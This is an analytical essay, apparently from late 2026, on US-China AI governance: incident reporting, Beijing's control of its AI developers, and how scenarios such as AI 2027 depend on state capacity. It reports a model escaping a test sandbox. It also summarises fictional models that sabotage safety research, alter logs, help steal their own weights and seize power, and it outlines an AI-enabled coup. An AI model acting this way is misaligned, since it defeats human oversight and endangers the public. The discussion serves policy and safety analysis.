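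A government that underestimated its rival's progress might slow its own AI development for too long and be overtaken, while one that overestimated it might refuse to slow down even though it had plenty of time. The second is closer to what Qian sees in Washington.

### The incident channel

Governments can also share information directly. On September 25, 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for warning about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and called the technology "Super Intelligence," while China said "in November" and called it AI.

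In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

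The United States and China held a first, brief AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks, with Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in charge. A separate AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from November 21. Three days before it was due, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话,下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for November. As of December 4, there was no confirmation that the delegations had met.

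The US and China also have to decide what to report. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, called for the November talks to define serious risks, set deadlines for reporting them, and decide what happens to a country that doesn't report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger for a report could be an AI agent getting into the other country's websites without permission. He told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents.

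The United States has no such federal law, and OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, the Chinese government would probably have noticed first and might have suspected a deliberate attack. The US government could have used the channel to say it hadn't ordered an attack, but it couldn't have explained what had happened until OpenAI worked it out.

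The channel could also reveal something about each side's progress. If one government reported that an agent had escaped from a secure test, the other would learn roughly what the agent could do. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former officials who see insight into China's advances and weaknesses as one benefit of AI talks. China could learn about American models in the same way, so both governments have a reason not to report their most alarming incidents.

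## How firmly does the Chinese party-state control its AI developers?

In *AI 2027*, China's leader starts taking over the country's AI industry in mid-2026. He has long distrusted software companies and preferred manufacturing, but hawks in the Communist Party persuade him that the race to AGI matters. AI companies must immediately start sharing information with each other. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, where they pool their algorithms, data and chips.

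The state also builds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data center and secure housing for the researchers. The collective soon uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the zone. The story describes no resistance from companies, ministries or local governments. But in the slowdown ending, the Party's control of the company doesn't extend to the AI. DeepCent's best model is misaligned and secretly betrays the Party in return for resources in space.

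In Plan A, Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek stay separate and keep training their own models, but Beijing holds them to limits that foreign inspectors check. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the two governments would "simply tell" chip companies and factories to supply only licensed customers. Plan A therefore assumes that the Chinese state can restrain its companies and let outsiders monitor them, whereas *AI 2027* assumes that it can reorganize an industry in a year.

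The slower counter-scenarios give much less detail. Narayanan and Kapoor's defenses don't depend much on Beijing, because a hospital can repair its software whatever Chinese developers do. The Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario includes a late ban on open-weight models, and so assumes that Beijing can act quickly against its own companies but is slow to notice the danger.

### No sign of a merger

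By December 2026, there was no public evidence that China had merged its leading AI developers or pooled their computing power. Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek were still releasing competing models. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes their rivalry as brutal. Qian adds that Chinese companies have little incentive to exchange data, whereas researchers in the DeepCent collective share their datasets.

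DeepSeek, the company most like DeepCent, sought money from investors instead. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported in October that it was raising at least $12 billion, with backing from Tencent, which develops competing models. BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* later reported that the round was about $15 billion and that 27 percent of the money was state-owned. That is roughly $4 billion, of which the national AI fund supplied only about $150 million. The 27 percent is a share of the new money, not of the company, so it doesn't show that the state controls DeepSeek.

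Much of the computing power would also have been hard to move to Tianwan. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, estimates that chips used remotely supply nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Much of the remote capacity is in Southeast Asian data centers. Beijing could still pool half of the total from chips inside the country, but it would have to take them from companies that already have too few.

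Officials could have set up a secret system for sharing research, and the merger in the scenario isn't complete until 2027, but half of a country's AI chips at one power plant would be difficult to hide from satellites. *AI 2027* describes its forecasts through 2026 as substantially more grounded than the later ones, so this counts as a forecasting error. The scenario was more accurate about timing, since Beijing did tighten its control over AI companies in the spring and summer of 2026, mainly by stopping people, technology and companies from leaving.

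### What the regulators see

Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. The United States has no equivalent, and Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that the requirement gives China a way to hold back a dangerous model.

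The assessment mostly covers what a model writes. The standard behind it lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values," discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. Companies draw their tests from a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and a model capable of breaking into a power grid could pass them all.

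The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer that built something like Agent-2 and kept it for research wouldn't have to register it. From these rules alone, the Chinese regulator would therefore know little more about internal deployment than the British institute does in *AI 2027*.

Officials can also learn about AI development from people inside the companies. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate Party organizations, and a workplace with three or more Party members normally has a cell. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board. A director or cell secretary can ask questions that an outside inspector wouldn't think of. But a Party official inside a company may know no more about training runs than a minister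 does, and the public can't tell what technical information directors and cell secretaries pass on.

Regulators also investigate developers they suspect of misconduct. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Gizmodo reported in September that the Cyberspace Administration of China was looking into whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. The case concerned Chinese data reaching an American company.

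The clearest public warning about a Chinese model's behavior in 2026 came from abroad. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at UK AISI, though it didn't try to attack other companies' websites. Chinese testers may have seen similar behavior and not disclosed it, in which case other governments can't count on being told about it.

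### Chips, passports and takeovers

Beijing's attempts to direct the industry have had much more effect. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Chinese companies mostly couldn't buy it. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports that President Trump said Beijing had refused to let them because "they want to develop their own." The Hindustan Times article also says China has in effect blocked imports of the chip, and that many of the chips are sitting in Hong Kong.

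This is impressive discipline, since the companies badly wanted the chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese developers had reorganized their work around the shortage, partly by spending engineers' time on adapting models to domestic chips. But if smuggled chips make up a fifth of the supply, officials either can't find them or don't want to. Plan A would require Beijing to find these chips and hand over a list of them.

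Officials also can't make a chip work by ordering developers to use it. In August 2025, the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, but that the training kept failing and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for it.

The government also decides whether some AI specialists can travel abroad. In May 2026, unnamed people told Bloomberg that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed approval to leave the country, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials chose them for their importance to the country rather than their rank. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and state executives, but rarely on employees of private companies.

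In September, Bloomberg's sources said the spouses and children of some executives needed approval too. 정 (2026) notes in a Korean news report, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*, that new exit and entry rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, had come into force that month. Prior (2026) writes in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that the rules let authorities stop engineers and founders from leaving. Unlike the instructions to individuals, these rules are public.

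The state's most forceful intervention was against Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI-agent startup that began in China and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for about $2 billion. The Commerce Ministry reviewed the deal, and then the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency, led a security review. In April 2026, China told Meta to undo the purchase, according to Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives*. The *Financial Times* reported that two of the founders couldn't leave the country during the investigation.

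Meta gave up Manus after buying it, even though the startup was no longer based in China. But the Chinese state didn't take Manus over, and by October the startup had raised $500 million from investors.

| Measure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Registration of public AI services, since 2023 | Published regulation |
| Rules on human-like AI services, July 2026 | Published regulation |
| Exit and entry rules, September 2026 | Published regulation |
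| Draft export controls, October 2026 | Commerce Ministry announcement |
| Reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, April 2026 | Government decision |
| Block on H200 chips | Trump's account and press reports |
| Travel approval for AI staff and some families | Unnamed sources |
| Exit ban on two Manus founders | Press report |
| Pressure on DeepSeek to train on Huawei chips | Unnamed sources |

The published measures are the better evidence for what Chinese law allows, but officials rarely put informal pressure in writing, so the press reports are more useful for understanding how they use it. Several of these reports rely on the same news agency's sources, so they don't fully confirm each other.

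### Permission to publish

Chinese developers kept publishing the weights of strong models through most of 2026. In July, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought a change of policy might be close. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Chinese officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance around then about restricting access to their models. Yet when American executives called for a slowdown in September, Chinese companies were pushing further into open source, according to *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate* (Jing, 2026).

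The developers weren't defying the government. In a speech on July 17, Xi Jinping encouraged open source and also asked for AI to be secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security, and concludes that Beijing hadn't decided how to balance them. A company can find support in such a speech for either releasing its model weights or withholding them.

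The government became more specific on October 16, when the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. A developer would need a license to send the core technology of a leading model abroad, including its weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would be covered if it met any one of three conditions:

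- **Training compute of at least 10^26 operations.** No released Chinese model had reached this by October 20. The largest had used about a fifth as much.
- **At least 2 trillion parameters** (the numbers that make up the weights). Four Chinese models qualified, including Kimi K3, but none of DeepSeek's or Z.ai's did.
- **A place in the world's top ten** on measures such as performance, usage or safety. The draft doesn't name a ranking, so officials would have a lot of discretion.

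The 10^26 threshold is the same as in President Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 53, and the ministry said it had looked at international practice. The parameter threshold suits China better, because its developers are short of chips and often build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time. But a company could deliberately keep a model just below 2 trillion parameters.

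The licensing rules are still a draft, and the public could comment until November 15. But companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the export list, and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to state television said six days later that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing.

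The Chinese government was still learning what its companies send abroad, which suggests it did not already know everything about them. It also created the reporting duty in a day, while the US Congress has spent years debating one.

The ministry says the draft export rules aim to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control (*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, The Straits Times, 2026). The draft is milder than that aim suggests. Foreigners could still use the models through websites and apps (*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam, 2026), and open-source exports could get automatic licenses. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish their next models before the rules are final.

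These are export controls, like the American order against Fable 5, so they wouldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model or using it domestically.

### Are there any limits on dangerous research?

China's strictest new AI rules in 2026 covered human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as a friend or partner, and took effect on July 15. A December 2025 draft would have required companies to carry out a security assessment once they had a million registered users and to remind users to take a break after two hours. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba had decided to disable custom human-like agents before the rules took effect.

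Two of China's largest AI companies therefore withdrew a popular kind of product on the government's schedule. But these rules address the problem of lonely users, and companies can comply with them without testing whether their models have superhuman hacking abilities.

For severe risks, China has mostly relied on guidance. A nonbinding national framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons. In early November 2026, an official at the NDRC said the country was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines and wanted to build security into development. These could eventually become something like a frontier-safety law. As of December 4, no published Chinese rule appeared to require a developer to stop training a model because it was too dangerous.

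Companies have nevertheless become more careful about releasing models that can hack. Ding and Anderson report that after the ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive abilities. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest Qwen flagship. Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the proposal, but only after reviewing the model's security and warning organizations about flaws in their systems.

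The companies may have had commercial reasons too. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries, which is bad publicity for any developer. But the timing suggests that a Chinese ministry can change what companies release just by publishing a draft. In the United States, Anthropic made similar concessions only after a shutdown order.

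### Several ministries, many investors

No single Chinese agency is in charge of AI. The Cyberspace Administration registers services, the Commerce Ministry handles exports, and the NDRC led the Manus review and is now working on safety standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese AI governance as the work of several ministries whose priorities have shifted over time. An agency that wants growth and one that fears leaks may give the same company different instructions.

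Local governments have their own interests. In March 2025, investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, now called Z.ai. A city that has invested in a local developer won't want its researchers to move to a power plant in another province. The smaller developers are also unprofitable and have to keep releasing models to raise money. A pause that Alibaba could easily survive might bankrupt Moonshot, so Beijing would probably have to pay for any long halt.

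American policy also limits Beijing's control. In November, Washington said data centers would need a US license to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. If the rule works, American officials will be able to influence some Chinese training runs. The same article mentions that a Shanghai investor's post about the "darkest hour" of China's AI models circulated widely before it was taken down.

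### What the specialists disagree about

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that the party-state's control is strong. He says AGI is a top priority within an increasingly centralized planning system, and that the Party wants to tie the most capable models to its own rule. One of his examples is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and the science ministry. Anthropic makes a similar assumption in its scenarios for 2028, where it refers interchangeably to "the CCP's access to compute" and the companies that use it.

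Other specialists see less unity. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were running several AI races at once and cared more about efficiency, adoption and robots than about AGI. The consultancy Sinolytics notes that the central government hasn't formally made AGI a policy goal, though the Politburo stressed AGI's importance in April 2023. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, prefers the term "managed pluralism" to the usual description of the industry as state-controlled.

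These views differ more on what Beijing wants than on what it can do. A government could allow a lot of competition and still be able to end it. The record of Chinese regulation supports this. In November 2020, regulators stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history, by Jack Ma's financial company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. If Xi wanted to close an AI developer immediately, no court would keep it open, and its founders might be barred from leaving the country.

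It is much less certain that he would know he needed to, because he would depend on the kind of auditing that Friedman thinks China does poorly. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on a different proposed treaty, warns that the treaty's designers misunderstand how one-party systems work. An official in such a system may have good reason not to report bad news, especially about a project his superiors have praised.

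Beijing's power to punish AI developers, like the power of Mann's Red Queen to behead anyone within reach, depends on knowing whom to look for. Almost everything Beijing is known to have stopped was easy to notice: a share sale, a takeover, a shipment of chips, a trip abroad. An unreleased model that deceives its developers would be harder to notice, and there is no public case of Chinese officials discovering one.

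The Chinese state could probably carry out the merger in *AI 2027*, although it would be slower and more expensive than in the story. By late 2026, its leaders hadn't chosen to do so. Plan A would require Beijing to prove to American inspectors that every large Chinese developer had stopped training. Beijing has shown less sign of being able to do that, although most developers would obey if it ordered them to stop tomorrow.

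## Would a more capable state change how these stories end?

This table compares what five accounts of advanced AI assume about governments with events in 2025 and 2026. "Closer" means events resembled the assumption, "further" means they didn't, and "no evidence" means nothing has tested it yet.

| | Visibility | Expertise | Speed | Will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | The leading company briefs officials early (further for accidents, no evidence for new abilities) | Officials rely on the company's judgment (closer) | The president acts within weeks, and Congress is too slow (closer) | Officials put the lead over China first, at least until a leak (closer) |
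| *Situational Awareness* | Officials see the work from inside a state project (no evidence) | Leading researchers work for the project (no evidence) | The project exists by 2027 or 2028 (no evidence) | Officials want control once they see AI's military value (closer) |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Regulators mainly need to see AI in use (further) | Each industry's regulators know their own field (no evidence) | Slow adoption leaves time to react (closer) | Legislatures pay for resilience (further in the US) |
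| Buterin's reply | Transparency rules cover AI companies (closer in the EU and a few US states) | Local defenders have good AI of their own (no evidence) | Defenses spread before a hostile AI can win (no evidence) | Governments invest in defense (no evidence) |
| Plan A | Inspectors and the public can see training runs (further) | Outside researchers fill gaps in government (closer) | Two governments set up inspections in about a year (further) | American and Chinese leaders choose to slow down (further) |

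The ratings are rough judgments. Plan A's deal happens in 2029, so its rating of "further" means governments would have to change a lot, not that the plan has failed.

An unrealistic assumption matters most if correcting it would change how the story ends. One way to test this is to change only that assumption.

### *AI 2027* with independent testers

If the government in *AI 2027* hired its own testers in February 2027 and gave them the weights of each new OpenBrain model, they would find no plot for months. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, and Agent-3 is often dishonest but isn't working against its developers. Agent-4, the first model that works against them, arrives in September and the committee votes in October, so the testers would have only a few weeks to examine it.

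The evidence at that point is suggestive. OpenBrain's researchers notice that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been devoting part of its ability to sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity suggest it often thinks about deception and takeover, but they also give false alarms. Skeptics add that Agent-4 couldn't do much harm anyway while Agent-3 monitors it.

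Government testers with access to the weights could improve on this by questioning isolated copies of Agent-4 before the vote, without interrupting OpenBrain's work. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, researchers question isolated copies after the vote, but they also use a lie detector trained on lies that come to light after OpenBrain has locked Agent-4's shared memory. The testers wouldn't have that detector, so they would probably bring the committee stronger evidence but not proof.

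Whether stronger evidence would change the committee's vote depends on how strong it is. A member might think there is a 30 percent chance that Agent-4 is misaligned and be willing to vote to stop at 50 percent. A test result three times as likely from a misaligned model as from an aligned one would raise the member's estimate to 56 percent (0.9 ÷ 1.6). A result only 1.5 times as likely would raise it to 39 percent, and the member would still vote to continue. Two members would have to change their minds to reverse the 6–4 vote.

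If the evidence stays inconclusive, the outcome depends more on who bears the burden of proof than on the testers. In April 2027, OpenBrain expects anyone who doubts its methods to justify the doubt. The checkpoints in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would instead require developers to justify continuing. Under that rule, an inconclusive test would stop Agent-4 even if no member's estimate changed. A government that wanted its testers to affect the October vote should therefore adopt the rule in February, before anyone knows which model the rule will stop.

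*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* makes a similar change. After an AI's error kills four hospital patients, Congress requires companies to give their models' weights to the Energy Department and authorizes $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. In October, the president orders Agent-4 and a rival company's model, Elara-3, to test each other under the department's supervision, and they run hundreds of tests in a week. Human scientists find the results ambiguous because Agent-4 has already altered its logs, but officials conclude that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, and the president shuts it down.

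By then, OpenBrain has relied on Agent-4 for its cybersecurity, and the model has helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. Agent-4 later publishes its weights, and more than a dozen governments start using it. Humans survive, but two misaligned AIs end up with three-quarters of space. Better testing and a willing president change the decision about Agent-4, but they don't undo the security failure. The most useful advice testers could have given in February might have been not to let a model guard its own weights.

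### The will to halt, without knowledge of China

If the committee in *AI 2027* were determined to stop Agent-4 but did not know how close behind DeepCent was, the vote would change, and the risk would depend largely on how long the halt lasted.

If DeepCent needs between one and six months to catch up, with every length in that range equally likely, a six-week halt has a 10 percent chance of losing the lead and a three-month halt has a 40 percent chance. Uncertainty about how far behind China is, therefore, is a poor reason to refuse a short investigation, though it is a much better reason to worry about a long pause.

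The slowdown ending takes more than a short investigation, because OpenBrain has to replace Agent-4 once it has proof that the model is misaligned. Agent-4 could make AI research 70 times as fast, but its safer replacement manages only 20 times, and by December DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain regains the lead because the government has forced a merger that gives it five times DeepCent's compute. A government that was willing to halt but couldn't make up the lost time would have fallen behind. An American halt also doesn't make DeepCent's model safer. DeepCent's leaders suspect that their model is misaligned too, but they are afraid to slow down and choose a quick fix that doesn't work.

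A treaty could reduce the need to know how advanced China's models are. *AI 2027* lists four ways to check compliance: spying, inspecting chips that both sides have switched off, attaching monitoring devices to chips, and using AI lie detectors on officials. Switched-off chips would be the easiest to check. *AI 2027* estimates that a hidden cluster with 5 percent of a country's former compute could do research only about 5 percent as fast. Two months of full-speed work would take about 40 months (2 ÷ 0.05), so a rival could cheat for a long time without gaining much.

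China would have to agree. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China asks for a pause when it is three months behind, and a more willing American government could accept. Officials could also infer from the offer that China was probably behind, since a country that expected to win would have less reason to make big concessions. In the slowdown ending, talks fail because neither government trusts the technology enough or wants to look weak, so a more willing American government would not be enough.

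### Normal technology without resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and want governments to use the time to build defenses. If AI spreads slowly but nobody pays for the defenses, some harms grow much faster than others.

Harms from ordinary use, such as unfair hiring software, grow roughly as fast as adoption. The share of American firms using AI has been rising by about half a percentage point a month, so regulators would still have time to respond to many of these harms.

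Cybercrime can grow faster because criminals don't need a company's approval to adopt a new tool. If every hospital has the same software flaw and 10 percent of those still vulnerable fix it each month, 28 percent still have it after a year. If only 2 percent fix it each month, 78 percent still have it, and attackers have almost three times as many targets. They may also have found new flaws by then.

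An engineered disease could grow fastest, because once it escapes it spreads without further use of AI. If each patient infects three others and each round of infection takes five days, one case leads to 729 new infections in the sixth round, a month later (3^6). If clean air and early testing halve transmission, that number falls to about 11 (1.5^6). *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises whose 119 participants faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

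The argument that slow adoption gives society time is strongest for harms that depend on many organizations adopting AI. It is weaker for cybercrime and disease, where Narayanan and Kapoor rely most on resilience.

Regulating the developer may not make up for missing defenses. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a crisis in which criminals exploit a fictional model called FlowGPT. In the second round, another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards. Officials can no longer stop the attacks by pressuring FlowGPT's developer, so they have to rely largely on the defenses they already have.

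### What players in government roles do

Tabletop exercises at least let researchers watch people make these choices. Kokotajlo and his co-authors ran about 25 of them while preparing *AI 2027*. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a later exercise with a dozen people, based on the published story. One person played the US president, another his chief of staff, and a third the entire AI safety community, while the author played a rogue AI.

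Kokotajlo thinks the months of upheaval and the grand treaty in the follow-up scenario are a little too fast and too optimistic, but he takes them seriously because similar things happen quite often in the exercises.

A player in two of the project's exercises saw opposite results. In one, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and the humans won easily because they arranged a pause. China made a counterproposal but couldn't persuade even Brazil to support it. In the other, China was the competent and worried government, and the AIs won easily. China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't want to stop. This suggests that the outcome depends heavily on which state is capable. But these were two games, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly in the second.

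RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. In each two-hour session, participants played senior National Security Council members advising the president. The scenario began with a cyberattack on self-driving cars, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were taking over factories.

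The players wanted information above all. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They didn't think the United States could do both. They also didn't know which systems the government could shut down separately, or whether it could manage a wide shutdown.

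Players asked for a team that could analyze an AI model quickly, but weren't sure how to create one, because most of the experts work for AI companies. This fits the idea that a government can be willing to act but not know what to do. Players also asked who the attacker was, but that isn't surprising, because the designers hid the attacker's identity in the first round.

The participants were also less like a real cabinet than their roles suggest. Of the 50 participants across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those played in the last run. In the other three runs, 33 of the 39 players were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. The results therefore partly reflect what policy researchers think officials should ask.

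The European exercises deal more with governments' willingness to act. In their scenario, the government had publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer, so it could not act against the company without admitting that its own oversight had failed. A government that funds an AI developer may learn more about its models, but it also has more to lose by stopping the developer.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, players representing the CIA, the State Department and other agencies had to respond to incomplete information about a Chinese AGI. They struggled to work out how to verify the intelligence and what response would be proportionate. A willing but uninformed committee would face the same questions in *AI 2027*.

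Role-play is weak evidence of what a real government would do. Players don't risk their careers, answer to donors or watch the stock market fall. The organizers decide how capable the AI is and when the crisis begins, and people who accept an invitation to an AI exercise are probably more interested in the danger than most ministers. *AI 2027* has a further problem because the people who wrote it also ran the exercises that informed it. Girven, who works on the RAND exercises, writes that their purpose is preparedness rather than prediction.

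Some results also rest on very little gameplay. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on one full-day exercise to recommend that governments act immediately, though it calls its findings preliminary. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted the exercise.

A better test would have many groups role-play the October meeting from *AI 2027*. Every group would receive OpenBrain's evidence, and half, chosen at random, would also receive a report from independent testers. If those groups voted to stop much more often, that would be reasonable evidence that such reports affect the decision, at least among people playing officials. The same design could vary the estimate of China's progress or the burden of proof.

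### When capacity makes things worse

A government that can stop an AI project can often speed one up too. In the slowdown ending, the merger that closes five rival projects also more than doubles OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute. A national register of chips would help inspectors enforce a pause, but a president could also use it to find data centers to seize. *Safety Features* warns that a careless or insecure government project could do more damage to national security than leaving AI to private companies.

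The companies' own staff still want the government to be able to do more. More than 1,200 people, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed their July petition for tools to slow AI down, Fortune (2026) reported. The government could build some of these tools, such as devices that confirm when chips are idle, without gaining the power to give one company everyone else's chips.

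A more alarming possibility is that leaders could use AI to seize power. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and AI systems could replace many of those people. *AI 2027* describes how this might happen, and refers readers to a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson and two colleagues. The steps are roughly:

1. A leader makes AI systems personally loyal, either by secretly changing their training or by claiming formal authority over them. A president could argue that military AIs must obey the commander-in-chief.
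2. The leader orders those systems to make the next models loyal as well.
3. The loyal models spread through the armed forces and government offices.
4. The leader takes power by force, or keeps holding elections that the AIs fake or manipulate.

The danger of a coup is greatest in the ending where humans solve the alignment problem, because an aligned AI could carry one out for whoever gives it orders, while a misaligned AI might not obey anyone. After the merger, one small committee controls OpenBrain's models, half the world's AI compute and the officials who command the military. Some of its members fantasize about taking over the world but hold back, partly because they fear their allies or the AIs would betray them.

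The danger would remain even if the state were kept weak, because an executive and a few security staff could give a company's models secret loyalties. A government without testers would be less likely to notice. Expertise helps because some methods for finding misalignment can also find secret loyalties. In the slowdown ending, the new models reason in plain English, which makes misalignment and secret loyalties harder to hide.

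*AI 2027* suggests that developers could train AIs to follow the law, test military systems to make sure they wouldn't help with a coup, and allow the most powerful uses only while many people are watching. The committee's shared logs make it hard for one member to plot against the rest, but they offer much less protection if most members plot together, because nobody outside the committee and its staff can read them.

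*Safety Features* relies more on people outside the chain of command. Besides the expert board, the project would have auditors examine how it managed risk. Employees who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue for them. The project would also prepare a plan for responding to an attempted takeover by its own leaders, though those leaders might be in charge of writing it.

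Courts and legislatures provide another check, but they are slow. The Supreme Court took almost eight weeks to stop Truman's seizure of the steel mills, and in 2026 two courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Congress can refuse to fund a project if it knows the project exists. Publicity can work faster. In *AI 2027*, the newspaper leak leads to subpoenas and a new committee within a month. According to Axios, Plan A would also spread power across more companies and countries so that no single group could control the most capable systems.

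The risk also depends on which capacity a government builds. Independent testers would add to its expertise and let it see more of what developers are doing, without giving it command of the models. A merger would give the same people control of both the models and the means of using them. Even testers would hold an extra copy of the weights, which a spy could steal or a president could demand. A government could limit that risk by having the testers work on isolated computers, and by giving the power to halt a project to people who have no authority to use its models.
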